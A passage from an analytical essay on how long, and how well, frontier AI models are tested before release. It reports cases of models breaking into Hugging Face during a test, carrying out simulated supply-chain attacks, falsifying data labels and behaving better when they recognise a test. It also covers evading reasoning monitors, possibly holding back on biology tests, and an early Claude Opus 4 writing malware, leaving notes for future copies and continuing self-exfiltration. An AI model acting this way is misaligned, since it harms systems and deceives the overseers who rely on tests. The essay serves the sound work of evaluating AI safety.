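Repairs take time too, and they partly reset the count of clean runs. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. Suppose testers find a fault on day 20 of a 30-day window and the developer retrains the model by day 23. If the old runs no longer count because they came from a different version, the remaining week of clean runs bounds the failure rate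 at 1 in 2,300, the same as a seven-day window. In practice, the old runs still provide some evidence when the repair is small. But when a fault is found late, the developer must choose between a brief retest and a later release, and a rival's schedule would matter most in that choice.

### Forecasting faults from small samples

Testers can sometimes estimate a failure rate too low for them to observe. Jones and colleagues could make forecasts from a few hundred queries because the worst query's chance of producing a harmful answer rises predictably as the set of queries grows. The logarithm of that chance shrinks toward zero by roughly the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

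Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 10^−6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A tester who has tried 1,000 queries and seen no harmful answer would then have good reason to expect trouble at 100,000.

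Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, because a check at real scale would have taken millions or billions of queries. They also did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model.

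Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs needed by altering the model. They adjust its internal activations so that it gives harmful answers far more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives 100 harmful answers in 500 runs, and each was 2,000 times more likely to come from the altered model than from the original. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of an answer, so the 100 answers add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 runs gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000 for the original model. On their benchmarks, the method matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. It requires access to the model's activations, which developers have and external evaluators often lack.

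Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. They break a rare event into less rare stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a longer one, and so on for four stages, the last event has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The tester finds it by concentrating on prompts that passed the previous stage. The method gave estimates with as few as 200 runs. The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but on those two they measured only excessively long answers. The prompts were also artificial, and the researchers say that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The method saves computing but takes some extra time, because the stages must run in order.

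Estimating the probability of rarer events is still out of reach for large models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but only for tiny models with one to four layers choosing a single token. Some of the older methods they tested often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events because the methods never found an input that caused one, and a hurried tester could easily mistake that zero for evidence of safety.

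These studies make a short test more informative about simple, well-defined faults, but none of them forecasts a complicated harm, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's computers.

### How far automation can replace time

When test runs are independent, automation can make a short test as strong as a long one used to be. A tester who can do four times as many runs a day as before learns as much in one week as used to take four.

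Williams and colleagues at OpenAI claim more narrowly that simulating deployment by replaying real conversations covers more situations, with less manual work, than writing tests by hand. The evidence partly supports this. For types of forbidden content that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's older tests, which used prompts that earlier models had handled badly.

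But assuming that each rate would stay the same worked about as well overall. The simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, it did so in 8. Like any other count, the simulation can also miss very rare events. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. If the conversations are independent, the chance of it appearing is about 10%.

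Those results come from single replies in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Long tasks are harder to simulate because a model may edit files or send requests to other computers, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge model shown a real and a simulated continuation side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original conversation, the code and records of past tool use, so automated testing may soon cover much more than chat.

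Automated testing still depends on graders that recognise failures. If an automated grader misses half of all failures, the upper bound from the rule of three doubles. The sequential work also remains, although AI systems may speed up parts of it, such as writing new tests or trying out prompts. Automation can therefore save much of the time that testers spend counting known faults, but it does not justify skipping elicitation or a retest.

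### Tests that the model recognises

More runs reduce random error, but not an error that shifts every run in the same direction. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could cause such an error.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real uses but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. A tester will see misbehaviour in 1 run in 100,000. Thirty days of testing at 1,000 runs a day will find no misbehaviour 74% of the time. When that happens, the tester will conclude that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, although the rate in real use is at least ten times higher.

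The 99% is plausible. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. In every group of traditional tests, the copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Formats such as exam-style questions often revealed that a transcript came from a test. But this copy was told to look for tests, and a model doing a task may not notice the same clues or act on them.

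Other researchers count how often a model shows awareness of being tested without such a prompt, usually in its written reasoning. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of Apollo Research, describes the first cases his team saw. Later figures come from Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, and the trade publication Forkast, which reports Apollo's result for GPT-6 Astra.

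| Model | Share of tests in which it showed awareness | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1–2% | Hobbhahn |
| Experimental OpenAI model, early in training | 2% | Hobbhahn |
| Same model, late in training | 20.6% | Hobbhahn |
| GPT-5 | 14% | Apollo Research |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 13% | Transformer |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning effort | 41.1% | Forkast |

The tests and definitions differ, so the table does not show a clean trend across models. The rise within one model's training is better evidence. Changes in how a model words its responses can also mislead. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and to changes in how the model phrased them.

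In the newest result, OpenAI reported, without giving a percentage, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi, who quotes the passage, suspects that the model recognized the biology tests and held back, which would explain why its scores barely improved. The scores could also have barely improved because the model was no better at some of the tasks. Outside evidence is mixed, with Sequitur Research finding large improvements and SecureBio finding both gains and losses.

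A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and in some models it does. Covert misbehaviour increased when Hobbhahn's team removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. When Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting that a scenario is fake, misbehaviour rose in some cases, although the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. But in GPT-5, Apollo traced the overall link between awareness and better behaviour to differences between the test scenarios. The effect is probably real, but nobody yet knows how much to correct a given test result for it.

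Counts based on written reasoning also miss cases where a model notices a test but doesn't mention it. This problem may be growing. OpenAI said in GPT-6 Astra's system card that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, and in some tests OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra even better at evading monitors of its reasoning.

More realistic tests should help. In Williams and colleagues' simulated deployments, measures of test awareness stayed within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations. But Hobbhahn says good tests now take much longer to build, partly because a tester has to fit the scenario to the model's false beliefs, such as those about today's date. He also worries that any remedy might only make awareness less visible. According to gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo saw no egregious misalignment when it tested Claude Opus 4.6, but it saw so much awareness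 that it expected to learn little "without substantial further" experiments. An extra week could have allowed some of those experiments, but would have been nearly useless if spent on more of the same tests.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A benchmark, or standard set of tasks, is saturated when models solve nearly all of it. If two models both score 98%, the benchmark cannot show whether one is far more capable than the other, and repeating it only measures those scores more precisely.

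This problem has already arisen with GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate without writing out its reasoning. Because the model solved nearly every task in the set, the result was only a range, from eight minutes to an hour. Tests of misbehaviour can saturate at the low end, where the developer learns little from another score of zero if every new model gets one.

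Harder tests are expensive. Axios reports that EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, its chief executive said, the company would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. Larger tests also use more computing. A developer with billions of dollars can afford this, but many external evaluators are nonprofits, and more testing time does not give them harder tests.

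### Faults nobody thought to test for

A tester also has to know what to look for. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI then built a new evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time. At that rate, a handful of runs would have revealed this behaviour if someone had thought of the new evaluation earlier.

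GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on the new evaluation. That is a real improvement, but if the evaluation had 300 independent cases, the true rate could still be 1%. A good score on one scenario may also be a poor predictor of performance on the next. According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute saw GPT-6 Astra carry out supply-chain attacks in simulated environments, creating fake identities and slipping malicious code into shared software.

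Barnett and Thiergart expect this problem to grow, because models learn from different material than people and may develop abilities that human testers would not think to check. Open-ended searches can partly address this. Williams and colleagues had an automated auditor search simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour, and found that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. But they applied it after the fact, to one fairly common fault. The auditor also cannot find a fault that appears only in uses absent from past conversations.

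Testing can cause harm, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Hobbhahn argued afterwards, in a post quoted by Axios, that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model would do damage during training or internal tests. Testing a dangerous model for longer in a poorly secured environment may therefore add risk.

Tests are still useful despite these limits. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are still among the best evidence about the safety of AI systems. But the limits would weaken a developer's advantage even if it had no rivals and a year to test. A model may behave better because it is being tested, and may do so in every one of a developer's thousands of runs, a problem investors don't face when they study market prices. So when a fault surfaces after a short testing window, race pressure is to blame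 only if a longer window, or better tests that the developer had no time to build, would have caught it.

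## How much has testing before release been shortened?

Testers reportedly had about six months to examine GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Two years later, some testers had less than a week with o3, a far more capable OpenAI model. These figures probably don't measure the same thing, so the more than twentyfold difference between them may not show how much testing time fell. Figures for other models are also hard to compare.

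| Model and release | Tester | Time available | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Not specified | About six months | Press report, two years later |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week | Press report, confirmed by a representative of the team |
| o1 series, 2024 | METR | About ten days | Online discussion, secondhand |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | Statement by METR |
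| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days, for some under a week | Press report citing eight people |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | "Relatively little time" | METR's statement, quoted secondhand |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days | System card by OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | Four business days | Press report (NPR) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 22 days | SecureBio's own report |

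The table has no figures for GPT-5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also has none for any model from Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's testers get more or less time than other companies' testers.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its preparedness evaluations of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date. These tests look for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and GPT-4o was the first major model to go through them. Three people familiar with the matter spoke anonymously for fear of retaliation. One said "We basically failed at the process", which suggests that this person took part. Before the testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

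A representative of the preparedness team, also anonymous, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to work. The one-week figure is fairly reliable, because people who disagreed about whether the tests were adequate agreed on how long they took.

Some of the work came before that week. The team had begun rehearsing a few weeks before the launch so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, the representative had also agreed with the company's leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier version, which the team had already tested, if the tests found anything alarming. OpenAI has said separately that more than 70 outside experts helped to assess GPT-4o, and that it used weaknesses in earlier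 checkpoints to design tests for later ones. One set of tests on a model can therefore be limited to a week while others run much longer.

The fallback plan makes the early party look less reckless, but it could help only if the tests revealed a problem within the week and someone recognised it in time. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, a panel that reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that it would have little time to analyse them.

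Two former employees made related complaints, but neither complaint is direct evidence about that week. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushed safety work to meet release dates, but he had resigned in February 2024, before these tests took place. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", but he was criticising the company's priorities in general.

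OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch was stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features at first to continue its safety work, and had committed to allowing more time in future.

### Days for o3

Outside testers of OpenAI's next models did not obviously benefit from that commitment. METR received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. In April the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper based this on eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* links the few days of testing to o3, and City AM's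 *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers sometimes had less than a week.

The newspaper's sources were probably close to the events. Its report appeared on 11 April, five days before METR published its results for o3, so the tests were either still under way or only just over. City AM quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". The tester would know how long their own access lasted, but perhaps not how long OpenAI's staff had tested or what access other outside groups received. City AM also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, but his point was that no law makes companies tell the public what their models can do.

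Some of the complaints were about missing tests. To find out how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer can fine-tune it on specialised data and see how much it improves. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for such misuse, but the Financial Times reported that it had done this kind of testing only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, gave a fine-tuning result only for GPT-4o. A developer can skip such a test without shortening the testing window, so the window's length is an imperfect measure of how much testing took place.

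Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI pointed to its automated tests and said the versions it tested were nearly identical to the final models. It also said that no standard requires fine-tuning tests, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly. In these outlets' reports, OpenAI did not dispute that testers had only days.

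METR's testing times are the closest thing to a series from one tester over this period. It reportedly had about ten days with early versions of o1 in 2024, and it had a week with GPT-4.5. TechTwisted's *AI Safety Concerns Rise as OpenAI's Testing Partner Reveals Limited Evaluation Time* quotes METR as saying it had "relatively little time" with o3, and reports that it had less time than with o1. These accounts would fit a modest decline in under a year, but the o1 figure is secondhand and "relatively little" is vague.

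Ten days seems to have been too short to test o1-preview and o1-mini fully. METR found that they were no more capable than the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently set an upper limit on their capabilities. Many of the models' failures looked fixable, and a small amount of work on their supporting software had already raised their scores substantially.

A test can be short even when the developer did not limit its length. METR spent one workday on elicitation for each DeepSeek and Qwen model, although the models were already public and no release date limited its work. Outside testers have limited staff and many models to examine, so they may use only part of the time available to them.

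### Why GPT-4 is a poor baseline

Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, summarises the Financial Times report as a change from months to days. The "months" are the six months for GPT-4, but neither The Decoder nor City AM identifies who had that long to test it. The six months may cover OpenAI's whole testing effort. If so, comparing them with one outside group's access to o3 greatly exaggerates the reduction in testing time.

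GPT-4's testers also had no established routine. OpenAI announced its preparedness team in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release. The testers had to decide what to look for and how to measure it, and some of the six months presumably went into this. Later testers could build on their work. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attacks it had discovered in previous rounds of testing.

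But old tests eventually have to be replaced. In GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI said it was retiring two of its three tests for the most serious biological capabilities and replacing them with three new ones. It had also retired the cybersecurity tests it once used to identify "High" capability, because models had saturated them. Newer models can also do more, and some of the tests they require are slow. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in a widely used web browser and turn them into a working attack. The model succeeded after 29 hours, but against a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. The test took 41 hours in total, more than half of a three-day window.

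Releases have also become so frequent that six months of testing for each model would overlap with the testing of others. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so six months of testing for GPT-6.2 Astra would have had to start in May, before GPT-6 Astra was released. If consecutive models are similar, it may be reasonable to test each one briefly and rely partly on what testers learned from the last. That is riskier when a new model is much more capable than the last, as GPT-6 Astra was in cybersecurity.

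There is still evidence of a decline despite these problems. According to The Decoder, people involved in OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough and lacked resources. Some of them were presumably comparing o3 with earlier models they had tested themselves, so their judgement does not depend on the six-month figure for GPT-4.

### Shorter and longer windows in 2026

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to study models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not name the testers or the developers they worked with, and its article includes no reply from a developer on this point.

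The complaint does not fully match the reports about o3, because some testers of OpenAI's models already had only days in April 2025. The people who spoke to Axios must have had weeks at some point, so they may have worked with another developer, had better access than o3's testers, or had longer windows for a while after o3. Short testing windows have clearly recurred, but the two reports do not show a steady decline from months to weeks to days.

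Both reports also depend on who chooses to speak. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This may explain why many testers speak anonymously, and some short testing periods probably never become public. But testers who had enough time also have little reason to call a journalist or to list time among a study's limitations.

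The system card for GPT-6 Astra gives firmer evidence. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version, and on two of them it could run the model at high volume and read its written reasoning. In one scenario, a simulated study of AI welfare, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would cause. A tester limited to 1,000 runs a day would have needed a month to do these 30,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so the newer model did much better in this scenario.

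Apollo nevertheless warned that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the testing window was limited and the model was often aware of being tested. At the highest reasoning effort, the model showed this awareness in 50.6% of samples. In three days, Apollo had time to count a known kind of misbehaviour precisely, but apparently not to work out whether the model would behave the same way outside a test.

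The UK's AI Security Institute also said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its work on how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. It did not complete the part of that work in which the model acts on its own over many steps. When OpenAI published the system card and released the model, the institute was also still investigating whether the model had carried out simulated supply-chain attacks only because it had guessed that the targets were not real. The model had carried out these attacks in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled this out.

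SecureBio provides the best evidence of a testing period that grew. NPR's figure of four business days appears to refer to SecureBio's testing of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio had 22 days between first access and release, including about 16 working days, or four times as many. Both models had the same developer and tester, and they were released less than three months apart.

The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the 22 days began with early variants of the model. SecureBio had about seven working days if the count starts on 6 November, when it received the updated launch candidates. That is longer than four, but well below the 20 in the voluntary standard for evaluators. Other outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra may have had more or less time. According to Zvi, they included the AI Security Institute, Irregular and Sequitur Research.

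OpenAI's internal testing may have grown longer too. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, the company began to require alignment tests before its staff could use a new Astra model, followed by a period of restricted internal use. It also built several of its alignment tests after it finished training GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks that summer. The new tests and restrictions probably added time between training and release, but the pause did not necessarily add two weeks of testing.

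Access can also improve without lasting longer. Apollo could read GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, but not GPT-5.6 Sol's. More organisations can also share the work. At least five outside groups tested GPT-6 Astra, including Irregular on cyberattacks and Gray Swan on malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads. Five groups with four days each have twenty days of testing in total, but none can run an experiment that takes a week.

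Even the end of a testing window can be unclear. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September and planned to offer it to most other paying customers later. It had also said it would initially limit advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers, so some testing of those abilities could continue after the official release date, much as OpenAI kept working on GPT-4o's multimedia features after that model's launch.

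### Late and missing safety reports

Outsiders can judge a testing window only if someone discloses it, and developers have sometimes published their safety reports late. OpenAI published the full *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, about three months after the model's launch. It had completed the preparedness evaluations before the launch, and some of the delay in publishing may be due to features that it had held back. By the time the card appeared, the Washington Post had already reported that the preparedness evaluations took a week.

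A report can also leave out a version of the model. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking that did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, and critics objected. OpenAI may have tested the Pro version thoroughly, but readers of that system card could not check.

OpenAI was much quicker with GPT-6 Astra, publishing the system card on the day of release. The card included the three-day limit on Apollo's testing and Apollo's doubts about the results. OpenAI then made several changes. On 9 September it expanded its warnings that finding no failures in a test does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original test wrongly. Prompt publication lets outsiders see how much time testers had, but a developer in a hurry may publish results it has not fully checked.

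### Who has lost testing time?

Establishing a reliable trend would require figures for the same tester and developer over many releases, all measured from first access to release. The available figures do not form such a series. METR's statements cover less than a year and include only one firm number, while SecureBio's figures cover two releases and show an increase.

The evidence that testing time has fallen is strongest for outside testers of OpenAI's models. Several have had a week or less with a major release, as the tester or OpenAI itself has confirmed for GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They probably had less time than GPT-4's testers did, though how much less is unknown. The evidence does not show that testing periods have kept shrinking since 2024, when they were already about a week long. The longest period firmly reported since then is also the most recent.

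The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's own staff. They are confirmed to have had one week for the preparedness evaluations of GPT-4o, and the Financial Times's sources said staff again had only days in 2025. But staff can test a model throughout its development, so a short final round may follow months of other work. OpenAI's new requirements in 2026 probably gave them more time.

The evidence doesn't establish that Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has shortened testing before release. Some of the testers who spoke to Axios may have been describing these companies, but no companies were named, so their complaints can't be tied to any one of them.

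## What is lost when the tested model is not the released one?

Developers often keep changing an AI model while others test it, whereas a home loan stays the same between a bank's review and its purchase. An external evaluator may spend its whole testing window on a checkpoint that no customer will use. Its results are then evidence about the public version only if the two versions are similar enough, or if someone repeats the important tests.

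Even a developer with no rivals would test early versions, because waiting for the final checkpoint would mean finding every fault just before release. Race pressure is more likely to matter once that checkpoint exists, because repeating the tests may delay the release.

### What can change after a test

After a test, the developer can train the model further to make it more capable or safer. It can also leave the model unchanged and alter what surrounds it, such as the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's first message), the tools the model can use, and the filters that check requests and answers. Any of these changes can make the earlier test result too alarming or too reassuring.

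| Change after the test | Why the risk may be lower than the test suggested | Why the risk may be higher |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | An erratic early version settles down | The final version gains dangerous skills |
| Safety training | The final version refuses requests that the early one answered | The model learns to hide a habit instead of dropping it |
| System prompt | New instructions rule out something the tested version did | New instructions push the model to finish its task at any cost |
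| Tools | The product lacks a tool that testers provided | The product can browse the web or run code, and the tested version could not |
| Filters | Filters block answers that testers saw | Testers had filters that the developer switches off for trusted customers |

Filters can also hide a change in the model behind them. With the filters off, an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of requests in SecureBio's test about evading screening. Earlier pre-release checkpoints, including GPT-6 Astra's, refused all of them. If an attacker got past the filters once in every 100 attempts, the early variant would have complied with about 98 of every 10,000 requests, and the GPT-6 Astra checkpoint would have complied with none. The variant sometimes swapped the dangerous input for a harmless one before helping, so some of this help would have been less dangerous.

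### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the best-documented case. Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. The checkpoint engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but advised Anthropic not to deploy the checkpoint, even internally.

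Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour, and attributed Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely" to the checkpoint obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. Most of Apollo's tests used prompts with instructions to pursue a goal above all else. In Anthropic's own tests, early versions would plan terrorist attacks if instructed to in the system prompt. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the dataset, made several other rounds of changes, and concluded that the final model was about as cautious as its predecessors.

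Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied instead on similar scenarios in its own tests, including an automated audit, and judged that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market. A commenter quoted in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread, called it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back after such a warning.

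Anthropic's explanation is probably mostly right, since it identified a specific cause, changed the training and saw the behaviour improve. But Anthropic acknowledged that this cause did not explain everything, and only a repeat of Apollo's tests could have measured what remained. When a model misbehaves in many scenarios because it obeys bad instructions, a tester can hardly tell whether it also has a weaker tendency to deceive without being told to. Any such tendency would have been easier to see after the fix.

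Some fixes came too late to have much effect. When Claude Opus 4 believed it had already copied itself off Anthropic's servers, it usually continued the escape. Anthropic added training against this only near the end of development, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. Anthropic did not consider it an immediate threat, because the model generally avoided starting such attempts and the company trusted its security to stop them. Results from an early test would still have applied fairly well to the released model.

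Anthropic was more thorough when testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. It generally ran every test on several checkpoints of each model, some with safety training and some without, and on the final candidates. Different checkpoints did best in different fields, so Anthropic reported all the scores to its decision-makers. If they relied on the highest of several noisy scores, they would tend to overestimate the model's abilities. A credit rating is too generous for the same reason when a bank publishes the best of three, but here the error would make the developer more cautious.

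### How similar is a near-final checkpoint?

OpenAI also gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 than the one it launched, according to its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025). METR estimated that this checkpoint had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about 30 minutes. OpenAI had shared internal results that placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, and METR's quick experiments seemed to agree with them.

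OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous capabilities throughout GPT-4.5's training and again on the launched model. It warned that exact scores in use might vary slightly with the final parameters, the system prompt and later updates. The last round of tests could have revealed a large jump in the abilities it covered, though it did not replace repeating METR's tasks. That round and the agreement between METR's results and OpenAI's make a large undetected difference between the tested and released models less likely.

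The evidence on the o1 series is thinner. METR reportedly tested early versions of these models in 2024. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled partly with an AI model, dates the end of METR's work on o1-preview and o1-mini to 9 September, three days before their launch. METR would not have seen any change OpenAI made after that. It already could not confidently set an upper limit on what the models could do, so a late gain in ability would have made its results even less conclusive.

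The same list suggests that the practice is common. GPT-4o's outside testers used versions at different stages of training and safeguard development. The red team at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, tested several checkpoints of GPT-5. SecureBio tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its release. Apollo received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and a second one two days later, but gave no formal assessment of either.

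According to The Decoder's summary of an April 2025 Financial Times report, a former technical employee of OpenAI called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company continues to develop. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Testing a near-final version may well be good enough for many purposes, because a model is unlikely to gain a major new skill from a few small adjustments at the end of training. But two versions that are very similar on average can still differ in a rare fault. If a fault grows from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 1 in 1,000, it becomes ten times as common but changes the outcome of only 0.09% of conversations, so the two versions would be nearly identical by most measures.

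How similar the versions need to be also depends on how close the model is to being dangerous. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 to assess whether it or near-future models might cause a catastrophic loss of control. If even a somewhat more capable model would be safe, testing a checkpoint slightly weaker than the final version matters little, but if the checkpoint is just below a danger threshold, a small gain could take the final version over it.

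METR asked OpenAI to fill in an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Such a checklist could also cover what the developer has changed since the test, although the evaluator would usually have to take the answers on trust.

### Safeguards that changed after the test

In newer cases, the late change is often to the safeguards. Before GPT-5.5's release in April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was unable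 to check the final version properly, and argues that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the release was safe.

Blocking the known jailbreaks does not show how long it would take to find a new one. A short retest could have given a rough answer. If experts still found jailbreaks at random times, averaging one every six hours, they would have only a 5% chance of finding none in 18 hours (e^−3). Assuming the experts were as skilled and well informed as before, 18 hours without success would therefore have been fairly good evidence that OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards. So a useful retest might take only two or three working days.

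OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's resistance to jailbreaks without the safeguards used in the public product. The results probably understate the product's protection, as OpenAI acknowledges, but they are still useful because they show what the model would do if those safeguards failed. OpenAI ran its tests for users under 18 with the relevant protections switched on, so readers have to check which version each score in the system card refers to.

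A model can also change after release, so even a test of the final checkpoint can become outdated. For example, the comparison scores for older models in GPT-6 Astra's system card may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI first launched. However, the developer has no launch date to meet when it tests an update to an existing model.

GPT-6.2 Astra needed at least two late repairs. In a passage Zvi quotes, OpenAI says it adjusted the model's refusals of high-risk requests after noticing that the model had become easier to jailbreak. Zvi describes the problem as only partly fixed. The other repair followed SecureBio's finding about missing refusals. SecureBio reported preliminary findings four days after receiving access, so it had time to retest a repaired variant before delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

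### What early testing can catch

OpenAI could make that repair because SecureBio tested the model before it was finished. If SecureBio had first seen the model on 13 November, OpenAI would have had four days to receive the finding, repair the model and arrange a retest, or would have had to delay the launch. Early tests also leave time for repairs that require more training, such as restoring the missing dataset in Claude Opus 4.

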